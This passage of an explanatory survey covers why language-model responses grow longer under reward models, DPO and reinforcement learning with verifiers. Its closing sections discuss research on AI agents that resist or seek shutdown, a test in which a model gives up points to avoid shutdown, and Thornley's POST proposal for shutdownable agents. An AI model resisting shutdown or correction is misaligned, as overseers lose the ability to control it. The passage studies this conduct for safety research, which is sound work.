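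All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, yet it often ranked the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models penalised wordiness, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

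This design holds correctness fixed, but the versions may differ in other ways. The wordy version, which the researchers prompted a language model to write, may explain a step more clearly or obscure it. Still, the result shows that not all current reward models follow the 2023 pattern.

Pooled statistics can hide this reversal. On a broader set of prompts and responses, the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, correlated positively with length (0.267). A model that penalises extra words within a task can still have scores that rise with length across prompts, because answers to some tasks tend to be both longer and better.

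Fein and colleagues corrected the bias by finding and removing a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated wordy correct answers from concise ones. The pooled correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model. It rose from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B, as expected, because that model was biased against length. Average accuracy on the broader test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

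### Taking length out of the score

Other methods change how the reward model is trained. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) gave the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training fitted the sum of the two outputs to people's choices, while extra loss terms pushed the length output to correlate with token count and the quality output not to. Reinforcement learning then used only the quality output.

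The correlation between ODIN's quality score and response length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared answers from models trained with this score to answers from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and they preferred ODIN's answers. The researchers chose models with similar average response lengths, so verbosity can't explain the preference, although each comparison used only 60 prompts.

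Zhao and colleagues argue that a straight line describes length bias poorly. They trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicted the model's score from the number of tokens alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping for longer answers. They then alternated between training the two networks, teaching the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve.

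Both papers report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and pairs in which it was shorter. Readers can calculate from these figures how often each reward model ranked the longer answer first.

| Longer answer ranked first | OpenAssistant comparisons | Anthropic comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 58% |
| Ordinary reward model | 78% | 65% |
| ODIN | 73% | 63% |
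| Fitted length curve | – | 57% |

The ordinary reward models exaggerated people's preference for longer answers on both data sets. ODIN reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it, even though its score had almost no overall correlation with length. When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN identified it only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. The fitted curve came close to the rate at which people preferred the longer answer.

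A reward model that matches that rate isn't necessarily accurate, because a perfect one might rank longer answers first more or less often than people do, depending on why people chose them. But the table shows that a reward model can tend to favour the longer answer within pairs even when the correlation is near zero.

Wang and colleagues took their method from causal inference. An unbiased score should stay the same when a response's length changes but everything relevant stays the same. They could not make pairs of responses that differed only in this way, so they enforced a weaker condition by sorting responses into bins by length and penalising the reward model when the distribution of scores differed between bins. Strengthening this penalty made shorter responses rank higher, and models trained with this method achieved a better balance of length and win rate than models trained with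 a simple length penalty.

Equal distributions in every bin follow from the causal condition but do not guarantee it. Requiring equal distributions can also erase a real difference in quality if long answers in the data are better on average. One version of the method reduces this risk by comparing preferred responses only with each other and doing the same for rejected responses.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

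Removing length bias can make a model less accurate and more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a current reward model, with and without a penalty on tokens. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence at their original levels.

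The paper interprets this as pressure shifting from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" because they take up tokens, and reward models already tend to give them lower scores. Fein and colleagues found the same tendency in all five of their reward models. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the damage, but it does not separate the effect of lost hedging from that of lost reasoning or detail.

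A test of the reward model alone could miss this kind of failure. The paper re-examined a published correction that subtracts a smooth length trend from the scores. Across five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models favoured short ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before it. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so a bias remaining among those answers is the kind that would affect training.

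None of the 30 published works the paper surveys reports enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it to something else. Most did not check what else changed in a model trained on the corrected score. The corrections may still have worked, and several improved the trained models' measured quality.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or new responses sampled during training. It also tends to lengthen answers. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than those with PPO.

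DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives each response an implicit score, apart from a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = β Σₜ log(π(yₜ)/π_ref(yₜ)),

where each token's probability depends on the text before it. DPO then fits the implicit scores to the comparisons in the same way as a reward model, by minimising −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

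The preference for longer responses in the data therefore affects DPO too. If the longer response wins 55.7% of comparisons and nothing else predicts the choice, the best fit again has a gap of 0.23. With β = 0.1, a typical setting, reaching that gap requires training to increase the ratio of the longer response's probability to the shorter one's about tenfold.

Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of preference labels on response length. They used different reward models to label the preferred response in each of the same 8,000 pairs, and kept the DPO settings fixed. With labels from an ordinary reward model, Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 254 tokens. With labels from the reward model corrected by the fitted curve, they averaged 174 tokens, and the win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%.

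DPO's sum over tokens can add to the effect. Suppose training raises the log-ratio by 0.01 on every token of the preferred responses. This adds β to the implicit score of a 100-token response and 3β to that of a 300-token response. A long response's score can therefore rise a lot even when each token's log-ratio changes only slightly. If the log-ratios are negative, the sum lowers the long response's score more than the short one's. The sum magnifies differences between responses of different lengths but, unlike the skew in the data, does not inherently favor long or short responses.

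SimPO, a later variant, replaces this score with the average log-probability per token:

r(y) = (β/T) log π(y).

It also drops the reference model and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Without a reference model, a plain sum of log-probabilities would strongly favour short text. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 100-token response would total −100 and a 300-token response −300. Dividing by length gives −1 for both, so the number of tokens no longer decides the comparison.

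Length normalisation does not remove the length bias in preference data. If the preferred response is usually longer, SimPO still raises the probability of that response's tokens and lowers the probability of the EOS token at the end of the shorter, rejected response. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can also reward predictable text. Adding 100 predictable tokens with a log-probability of −0.2 each to 100 tokens at −1 raises the average to −0.6, even if the added tokens contain no new information.

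DPO's quality improvements do not come entirely from length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO, using GPT-4 as the judge. The gain in win rate shrank when they matched the lengths of the compared answers, but it did not disappear.

### Verifiers compared with reward models

If comparison data cause the growth in length, replacing the reward model with an automatic check should remove that cause. Comparing two ordinary training runs is a poor test of this, because they usually differ in their prompts as well as their rewards. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied prompts and rewards separately.

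Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. The training used no KL penalty, discounting or entropy bonus, and the loss weighted every token in a batch equally. These choices excluded several other pressures on response length. The verifier checked only final answers, while the reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored whole responses without seeing a reference answer.

The base model's median answer to open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models, was 668 tokens long.

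| Training prompts | Trained with a verifier | Trained with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | about 435 | 400 |
| Questions from many fields | about 435 | 528 |
| Half maths, half chat | – | 665 |
| Chat | – | 729 |

The kind of prompt affected answer length at least as much as the source of the reward. Training with a reward model produced slightly shorter answers than training with a verifier when the prompts were maths problems, but longer ones when they were questions from many fields. Median length exceeded the base model's only after training on chat prompts alone, when it was about 9% higher.

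The fall in chat response length to about 435 tokens under the verifier is harder to explain. The verifier never scored a chat response, so the shortening must have carried over from training on other questions. Median answers to maths problems stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in all the trained models, close to the base model's 466, so the fall was not part of a general shortening.

The choice of average matters on Arena-Hard, a second set of open-ended requests. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised the median response length from 613 to 970 tokens but lowered the mean from 1,444 to 1,062. The mean fell because the model learned to stop before the 4,096-token limit. About a quarter of the base model's responses ran to that limit, compared with 1.4% after training.

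The longer chat answers also seem to have been better. Adjusted for length and formatting, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 77.0% for the model trained on chat prompts and 62.8% for the model trained on maths with a verifier. The judge was another language model, so the adjustment does not fully separate useful content from other features that lead such judges to rate an answer higher.

Training with the same reward model made the median AlpacaEval answer 40% shorter or 9% longer than the base model's, depending on the training prompts. A general preference for length would not predict this pattern. It is easier to explain as the result of habits learned from particular kinds of request.

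## Experiments with automatically checked rewards

When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a correct response earns the same reward at 200 tokens as at 20,000. Yet models trained this way often write longer responses as training continues. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Its responses lengthened steadily throughout training.

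Longer reasoning may produce correct answers more often, in which case training for accuracy also trains for length. The loss function may also change length in a direction that the reward does not favour. Or the model may no longer end its responses reliably, so it keeps generating text after the useful part. All of these could happen in one run, so we cannot distinguish them from a graph in which length and accuracy rise together. Experiments that change one thing, such as the loss or the questions, are more informative.

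### When long answers are right more often

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) study a task simple enough to trace each step of the growth in response length. The input is 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A small transformer (four layers, roughly 0.8 million parameters) first learned to predict example texts. A quarter of the examples worked out the product one number at a time, using 50 tokens. The rest gave only the answer, in one token. Every example ended with an EOS token.

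The model quickly learned the step-by-step method but could not learn to find the product in a single step. After this first stage, about 25% of its responses were long and correct. The other 75% were one-token guesses, which were correct half the time.

Let p be the share of long responses. The first token of a long response only copies the first input number. Once the model has written that token, its stopping probability is

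(1 − p) / (1 + p),

or 0.6 when p is 0.25. Software that always takes the most probable token therefore stops there, and its accuracy is no better than chance.

Reinforcement learning then raises the share of long responses. The simplest algorithm in the study, STaR, samples responses, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest. Out of 1,000 responses, 250 long ones and 375 short ones remain, so 40% of the training responses are now long. The model learns this new mix, and the next round starts from there. Each round changes the share of long responses from p to 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long response. The table applies these formulas.

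| Round | Share of long responses | Stopping probability after the copied token | Accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.60 | 63% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.43 | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 0.27 | 79% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.16 | 86% |

Once p passes one third, the EOS token is no longer the most probable after the first token. Software that always picks the most probable token will then write out the whole calculation and always get the right answer. Reaching this threshold would have taken six rounds if long examples had made up only 1% of the text. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simpler, linear model.

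In the experiments, responses grew from 1 token to 50 and accuracy rose from chance to 100% with STaR, GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. Text prediction alone still failed after about ten million examples.

The stopping condition alone explains the growth in response length here, since stopping after the first token scores 0.5 on average and continuing scores 1. GRPO's division by length would counteract this growth by favouring short correct responses. Difficulty doesn't explain the growth either, since every question has 50 numbers and the wrong answers are the short ones.

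The task is easier than most because the training text already contained correct long solutions and nothing longer than 50 tokens. When reinforcement learning began too early, responses still lengthened but the model did not always become accurate, so length alone is not a reliable sign of success.

The same pattern appeared in harder tasks. Small GPT-2 models learning to multiply five-digit numbers went from almost no correct answers to nearly 100%. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on school maths problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to that of a model that had seen worked solutions for every problem, and its responses lengthened as it improved. The responses then kept growing, along with accuracy, and stopped resembling the worked solutions. The researchers suspect that this later growth drew on text from the model's original training,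 but the parity task cannot test this explanation.

Large base models do occasionally produce long attempts, which training could make more common. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's responses included self-reflection more often, but those that did were not necessarily more accurate. The parity mechanism requires long responses to succeed more often, which this comparison does not show.

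### The same training with a different divisor

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether the loss function lengthens responses by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, with standard GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Both runs used questions from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

Responses lengthened in both runs while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. In a similar comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, after extra training on maths text, responses also grew under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO largely avoided this growth.

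The early growth in response length in both runs is consistent with longer reasoning earning more reward, and the later growth under GRPO is consistent with the loss itself increasing length. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each change.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of the divisor. It compares GRPO's average within each response with DAPO's average over all tokens, and keeps the division by the standard deviation in both. In runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers became much longer than right ones under GRPO's rule. The same happened with DRPO, which also divides by response length.

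DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, stayed stable under both rules, probably because its responses to the same question varied less in length. The standard deviation of length was 45% of the mean, compared with 110% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This fits the theory, since dividing by length can distort the update only when the lengths differ.

### Four problems the model never solves

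Fatemi and colleagues tested a case in which longer reasoning could not raise the reward. They used PPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in extensive sampling. Every response scored −0.5, and the length limit was 20,000 tokens. Responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did.

No response earned more than any other, so the responses cannot have grown longer because better reasoning was rewarded. The model also kept giving final boxed answers, since omitting one would have scored −1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can lengthen responses even when the reward gives no incentive for length.

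It is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation, that minimising the loss drives the growth in length. Averaging the loss over tokens makes a constant penalty look smaller in a longer response, so length and loss would be linked whatever had made the responses longer. The researchers nevertheless present this link as direct proof. A second run that summed the loss over tokens would have tested their explanation, although errors in the value network could still lengthen responses in that run.

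GRPO had the opposite effect on similar problems, where every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty remains. Fatemi and colleagues report that the same model's response length quickly fell below 80 tokens, and suggest that this happened because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. Their plot tracks the minimum length, so typical responses may have shrunk less. The explanation is incomplete because a model identical to its reference has no KL penalty at any length, so something else must have moved the model away from its reference first.

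The researchers then tried three sets of four problems that the model could sometimes solve, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Under both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses became shorter in every set. The researchers attribute the shortening to the loss, which favours shorter responses when rewards are positive. But this model's correct answers were already much shorter than its wrong ones. If that was also true among attempts at the same problem, rewarding correct answers would alone shorten responses, just as it lengthened them in the parity task.

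### Why wrong answers are longer

Fatemi and colleagues reported that the DeepSeek 1.5B model averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. This looks like the bias that GRPO's division by length should produce, but at least two other causes could contribute.

Hard questions could make wrong answers longer even if training had no effect on length. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that does not write long reasoning before it answers, averaged 1,107 tokens on MATH-500 when wrong and 529 when right. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, its averages were almost equal, at 406 and 383. Because the gap varies so much between tests, the questions probably account for much of it.

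Length can also cause failure directly. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit counts as wrong because it never gives an answer, even if the question was easy.

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but these averages pool many questions. The next best comparison is between training methods. Liu, Chen and colleagues started both runs from the same model and tested them on the same questions, so difficulty cannot easily explain why wrong answers were longer under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO. Difficulty can still explain much of the gap between right and wrong answers within each run.

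### Opposite directions under matched settings

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts both images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss function between runs. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

The reward gave 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for the required format, then subtracted up to 0.3 as a response approached the 4,096-token limit. Both runs used this reward, so it cannot explain why they diverged.

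Averaged over six tests, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% with GRPO, which lengthened responses, and to 43.6% with GSPO, which shortened them. In these runs, then, the added length under GRPO did little for accuracy.

Harder training questions can also outweigh the loss function's effect on length. GSPO shortened responses when the model trained on ViRL39K, a mixed set of questions about images. When the researchers added a set of maths problems that need longer reasoning and kept the same loss function, responses grew.

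Longer responses did come with higher accuracy in the tests of LUSPO, the researchers' own method, which cancels GSPO's division by length:

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On AIME 2025, the larger model scored 59.2% with GSPO and 76.3% with LUSPO. The researchers attribute the gain to longer responses, which give the model more room to explore. But LUSPO also changes how much the model learns from each response, so the extra length may not explain the whole gain.

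Tang and colleagues compared GRPO, GSPO and two other algorithms on a much larger model, with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active for each token. GSPO again encouraged long responses the least. Here it only limited the growth in length, perhaps because training started from a base model that gave short answers and could improve a lot by giving longer ones.

Responses can also shrink because training is going wrong. In a preliminary run for *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, training made 16 updates to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each batch of responses. Response length and scores on two maths tests both fell. With smaller batches and a single update on each, length rose and scores stayed stable. During the failing run, the software that generated responses and the software that trained the model assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same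 tokens. The study suggests that this mismatch made training unstable, so the responses probably got shorter because of that instability and not because the model had learned to be concise.

### More tokens for little extra reward

Tang and colleagues found that responses kept growing without slowing when the reward stopped improving, which suggests that they don't grow only because longer reasoning earns more reward. They trained their 104-billion-parameter model with length limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, average responses were nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally higher.

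They call this "length inertia" and conclude that the model uses whatever length it is allowed. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that the lower limit may discourage long responses. The runs could differ for that reason even if the higher limit does nothing to encourage length.

The researchers also found that responses grew longer on questions the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, but this evidence has a different weakness. They seem to have picked these questions afresh from each training batch. As a model improves, harder questions enter the group, so the average length could rise even if no question got a longer answer. Tracking a fixed set of easy questions would rule this out.

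GRPO's division by length, the best-known bias, probably did not cause this growth, because the first stage of training summed the loss over tokens. A clear gain in reward does not explain the growth either.

Results from the final version of the trillion-parameter model show more clearly how much extra tokens improve scores. The user selects one of three modes with an instruction. On AIME 2025, the model scored 64.0% in the low mode, 88.1% in the medium and 91.0% in the high. Across all tests, the modes averaged about 2,400, 8,100 and 20,800 tokens, respectively. Going from medium to high added more than twice as many tokens as going from low to medium, but raised the AIME score by only 3 percentage points, compared with 24.

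*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports on three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each trained under length penalties of different strengths to test whether responses can become too long. Each comparison used the same starting model, questions and 16,000-token training limit. In many cases, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

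There were exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty did as well as or slightly better than its best penalised version. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, accuracy rose with length over almost the whole range for both Qwen3 models. Because each point is a separately trained model, the penalty may also have affected accuracy in ways other than by changing length.

The study also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer was correct more often, but the other answers scattered more widely, so the accuracy of individual responses eventually levelled off or fell. Because training rewards each response separately, the improvement in the most common answer cannot explain why responses grow past the length at which individual accuracy peaks.

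### When the model does not stop

Responses sometimes lengthen with text that isn't reasoning. Tang and colleagues tried two versions of the part of the reward that checks a response's format. Under the looser version, which required only that the model mark off its reasoning, responses lengthened rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found that the model gave its answer and then added garbled text without end.

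The stricter version rewarded a response only if it also put markers around the answer and followed them immediately with an EOS token. Under this version, the runaway growth in response length disappeared.

Under the looser rule, text after the answer did not affect the score, so the reward favoured neither stopping nor continuing. This explains why training did not correct the failure, but not what started it. Training may have made the EOS token less likely earlier in the response, where continuing does help, and this effect may have spread to later positions.

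Fixing the training signal restored stopping, as it did with the mismatched EOS tokens in on-policy distillation. This would not be expected if the extra text had increased reward by improving the answer.

The study of optimal length shows a sign of the same problem. It tested versions of the 1.5B DeepSeek model with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. The study uses this to show that cut-offs do not explain the fall in accuracy at long lengths. The result also suggests that many of these responses were not close to finishing, but token counts do not show whether they were stuck in loops or still working.

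### Shortening responses without losing accuracy

If all the extra tokens helped earn reward, removing them should lower accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train four models with and without a discount on later rewards. The discount applied only to the reward for correctness, and only reasoning tokens counted towards the delay. Discounted responses were shorter, so the researchers sampled more of them where necessary to train both versions on similar amounts of text.

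| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 14B, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 14B, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
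| Phi-4 14B, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 14B, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses were 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The large gains on AMC 2023 deserve some caution because the test has only 40 problems, so ten percentage points equal four problems.

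The researchers picked the discount that gave the shortest responses without losing accuracy in training, so the table shows only that some discount was harmless for these models. In separate experiments with Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts kept shortening responses but could also lower accuracy. Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

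At least some tokens in the undiscounted responses therefore did not contribute to the reward. The experiment does not show why they were there, because the starting models may already have been wordy. The responses were also fairly short, so the result may not apply to models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

Two other experiments made long reasoning much shorter. Fatemi and colleagues gave the DeepSeek 1.5B model further PPO training on just eight MATH problems, with no length term in the reward. Its average response over four tests fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The gain in accuracy came entirely from multiple-choice science questions, where it rose by 12.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the three maths tests.

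Tang and colleagues shortened their trillion-parameter model's responses between stages of reinforcement learning. They kept the shortest correct response to each question, had the model remove parts it classified as redundant, and trained the original base model on the shortened responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 89.1% to 92.3%. Selecting correct responses may by itself have raised accuracy, but much of the earlier length was evidently unnecessary.

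Developers can also penalise length directly, though this provides less evidence about why responses grew. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, penalised length in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about sound. Their reward scores reasoning against a list of criteria, and longer reasoning can meet more of them. They offset this with a penalty proportional to length, and response length stabilised.

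Ignoring long responses was less effective than penalising them. In the study of optimal length, lengths still increased when the model was trained on only the shortest 8 of every 16 responses. The study suggests that the model needed to learn from its long failures, which this method discarded.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What would distinguish it | What the experiments found |
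|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning earns more reward | Growth occurs without help from the loss and slows when extra tokens stop improving accuracy | True in the parity task. Larger models kept growing for little extra reward, and several became shorter at little or no cost in accuracy |
| The loss is divided by response length | Changing only the divisor changes how long wrong answers are on the same questions | Wrong answers were longer with the division in small models. A 104-billion-parameter model grew without it |
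| Other parts of the loss push on length | Length changes when all responses earn the same reward, or when only the algorithm differs | PPO lengthened responses at a constant −0.5. GRPO and GSPO moved length in opposite directions. Neither comparison isolated the responsible part |
| The model fails to stop | Text continues after the answer, and requiring an EOS token ends the growth | Both happened in the 104-billion-parameter model |
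| Hard questions produce long wrong answers | The gap appears without reasoning training and shrinks among attempts at the same question | Phi-4 showed the gap on maths but barely on multiple-choice science. The averages pool different questions, so the second prediction remains untested |

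## Choice experiments: when a length tendency counts as a preference

Training experiments can explain why a model's responses grow or shrink, but they don't show whether the model would choose the longer or shorter of two options. A choice experiment tests this by offering the model both options, either keeping their other consequences equal or adding a drawback to one, and recording which one it picks.

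### Preference as reliable choice

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Economists use similar definitions to infer people's preferences from what they buy. Thornley uses the word as shorthand and does not claim that preferences in the ordinary sense are only patterns of choices.

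Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) defend this definition in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They argue that a person who picks A over B 70% of the time is naturally described as having no preference, because if the person did prefer A, they would be deliberately choosing the worse option 30% of the time. Some economists instead say that an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo, but many choices have no status quo.

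Whether a language model makes a choice "every time" depends partly on how the software selects tokens. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.51 picks it about half the time if the software samples, and always if the software takes the most probable token. The same network would then have a preference only under the second setting. Researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities directly, but they must then decide how close to 1 counts as reliable.

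### Stricter tests for length

A model that reliably picks longer trajectories may do so because they lead to better results. Four further tests help identify a preference for length itself.

The simplest choice experiment makes the outcomes equal. Suppose a model can write a report in 40,000 timesteps or 60,000, and either report will score 8 out of 10. If the model reliably chooses one length, the score can't explain the choice, but something trivial could, such as a habit of picking the first option listed.

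Experimenters can test how strong a preference is by making the model give up points to act on it. In a prompt from *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, with its length rated from 0 to 10. A model that switches from 3 to 2 as the rating rises is giving up a point to avoid shutdown. The test is demanding because the model is also told that the goal is to maximise points. An experimenter could use the same format to offer 3 points for a 2,000-token answer and 2 points for a 200-token answer.

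A general preference about length should also apply to turns and running time as well as tokens. These measures can conflict, because an agent that ends each response early may need more turns and run for longer overall. A habit of producing EOS tokens early therefore doesn't clearly predict running time.

Finally, the choice should not depend on how the options are presented. If a model picks "extra runtime" but not "a later finish", or switches when the options swap places, it is probably responding to the wording or the order.

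### Does a preference need a represented goal?

The case for defining preferences purely by behaviour is that preferences defined this way can be measured, and that the definition is sufficient for many purposes. Someone who needs to know whether an agent will resist shutdown can work from its choices, whatever produces them. Thornley's proofs about shutdown use only facts about choice.

One objection to the behavioural definition is that very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. If each position in a text counts as a choice between stopping and continuing, then even the distillation student that kept writing because of mismatched EOS tokens preferred to continue, according to this definition. Someone who thinks a preference requires a represented goal would say the student had none, because it could keep writing without representing a long response as a goal.

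*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two meanings of "goal": target states, which an agent acts to bring about, and success metrics, which measure how well it does. Feedback can teach an agent its target states, but after training ends, the agent acts without further learning. A per-token penalty is a success metric. Brevity becomes a target state only if the trained model represents it and acts to achieve it.

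Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes a trained agent's behaviour but doesn't usually become its goal. In one example, a person rewards an AI for putting rubbish in a bin. The network is processing the rubbish and the bin when the reward arrives, so the update strengthens the computations that led the AI to put the rubbish in the bin, and doesn't automatically create computations about reward.

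A per-token penalty might make the EOS token more likely after a boxed final answer. The model could learn to stop there without representing how many tokens it has saved.

One objection is that training selects for networks that earn high reward, so it should favour those that aim at reward. Turner replies that training equally favours networks that aim at anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not generally aim to maximise it.

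Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, but has since accepted that a language model may already produce thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that RLHF may reinforce them. The same point is even easier to make about length, because chat models can already follow a request to be brief and so must represent brevity in some form.

Under Turner's argument, a model can still have a goal concerning length, but a length penalty in the training code is not enough to show that it does. Turner's behavioural test for a "reward optimizer" is that the agent must reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, though it need not represent reward explicitly. The equivalent for length would be a model that reliably gives up some success for a shorter or longer trajectory. If it also does so in unfamiliar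 ways, such as cutting turns after training that penalised only tokens, a represented goal becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The behavioural definition is central to a proposal for agents that do not resist shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

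The difficulty is that when an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one that both score 7. If the long one's score rises to 8, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown to get it. If the short one's score rises instead, the agent may seek shutdown.

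Thornley's solution is to train agents to have incomplete preferences that satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Length here means the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST sometimes picks a short trajectory that scores 7 over a long one that scores 8, and sometimes picks the long one. It does the same if the long one scores 80. But between two equally long trajectories that score 8 and 80, it always picks the one that scores 80.

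A model that always takes the shorter of two equally good trajectories violates POST, since a reliable choice between different lengths is a preference. Discounting and per-token penalties encourage this tie-break. An agent with this preference might also accept a slightly worse outcome to be shut down sooner, even though the preference seems harmless when both options are equally good.

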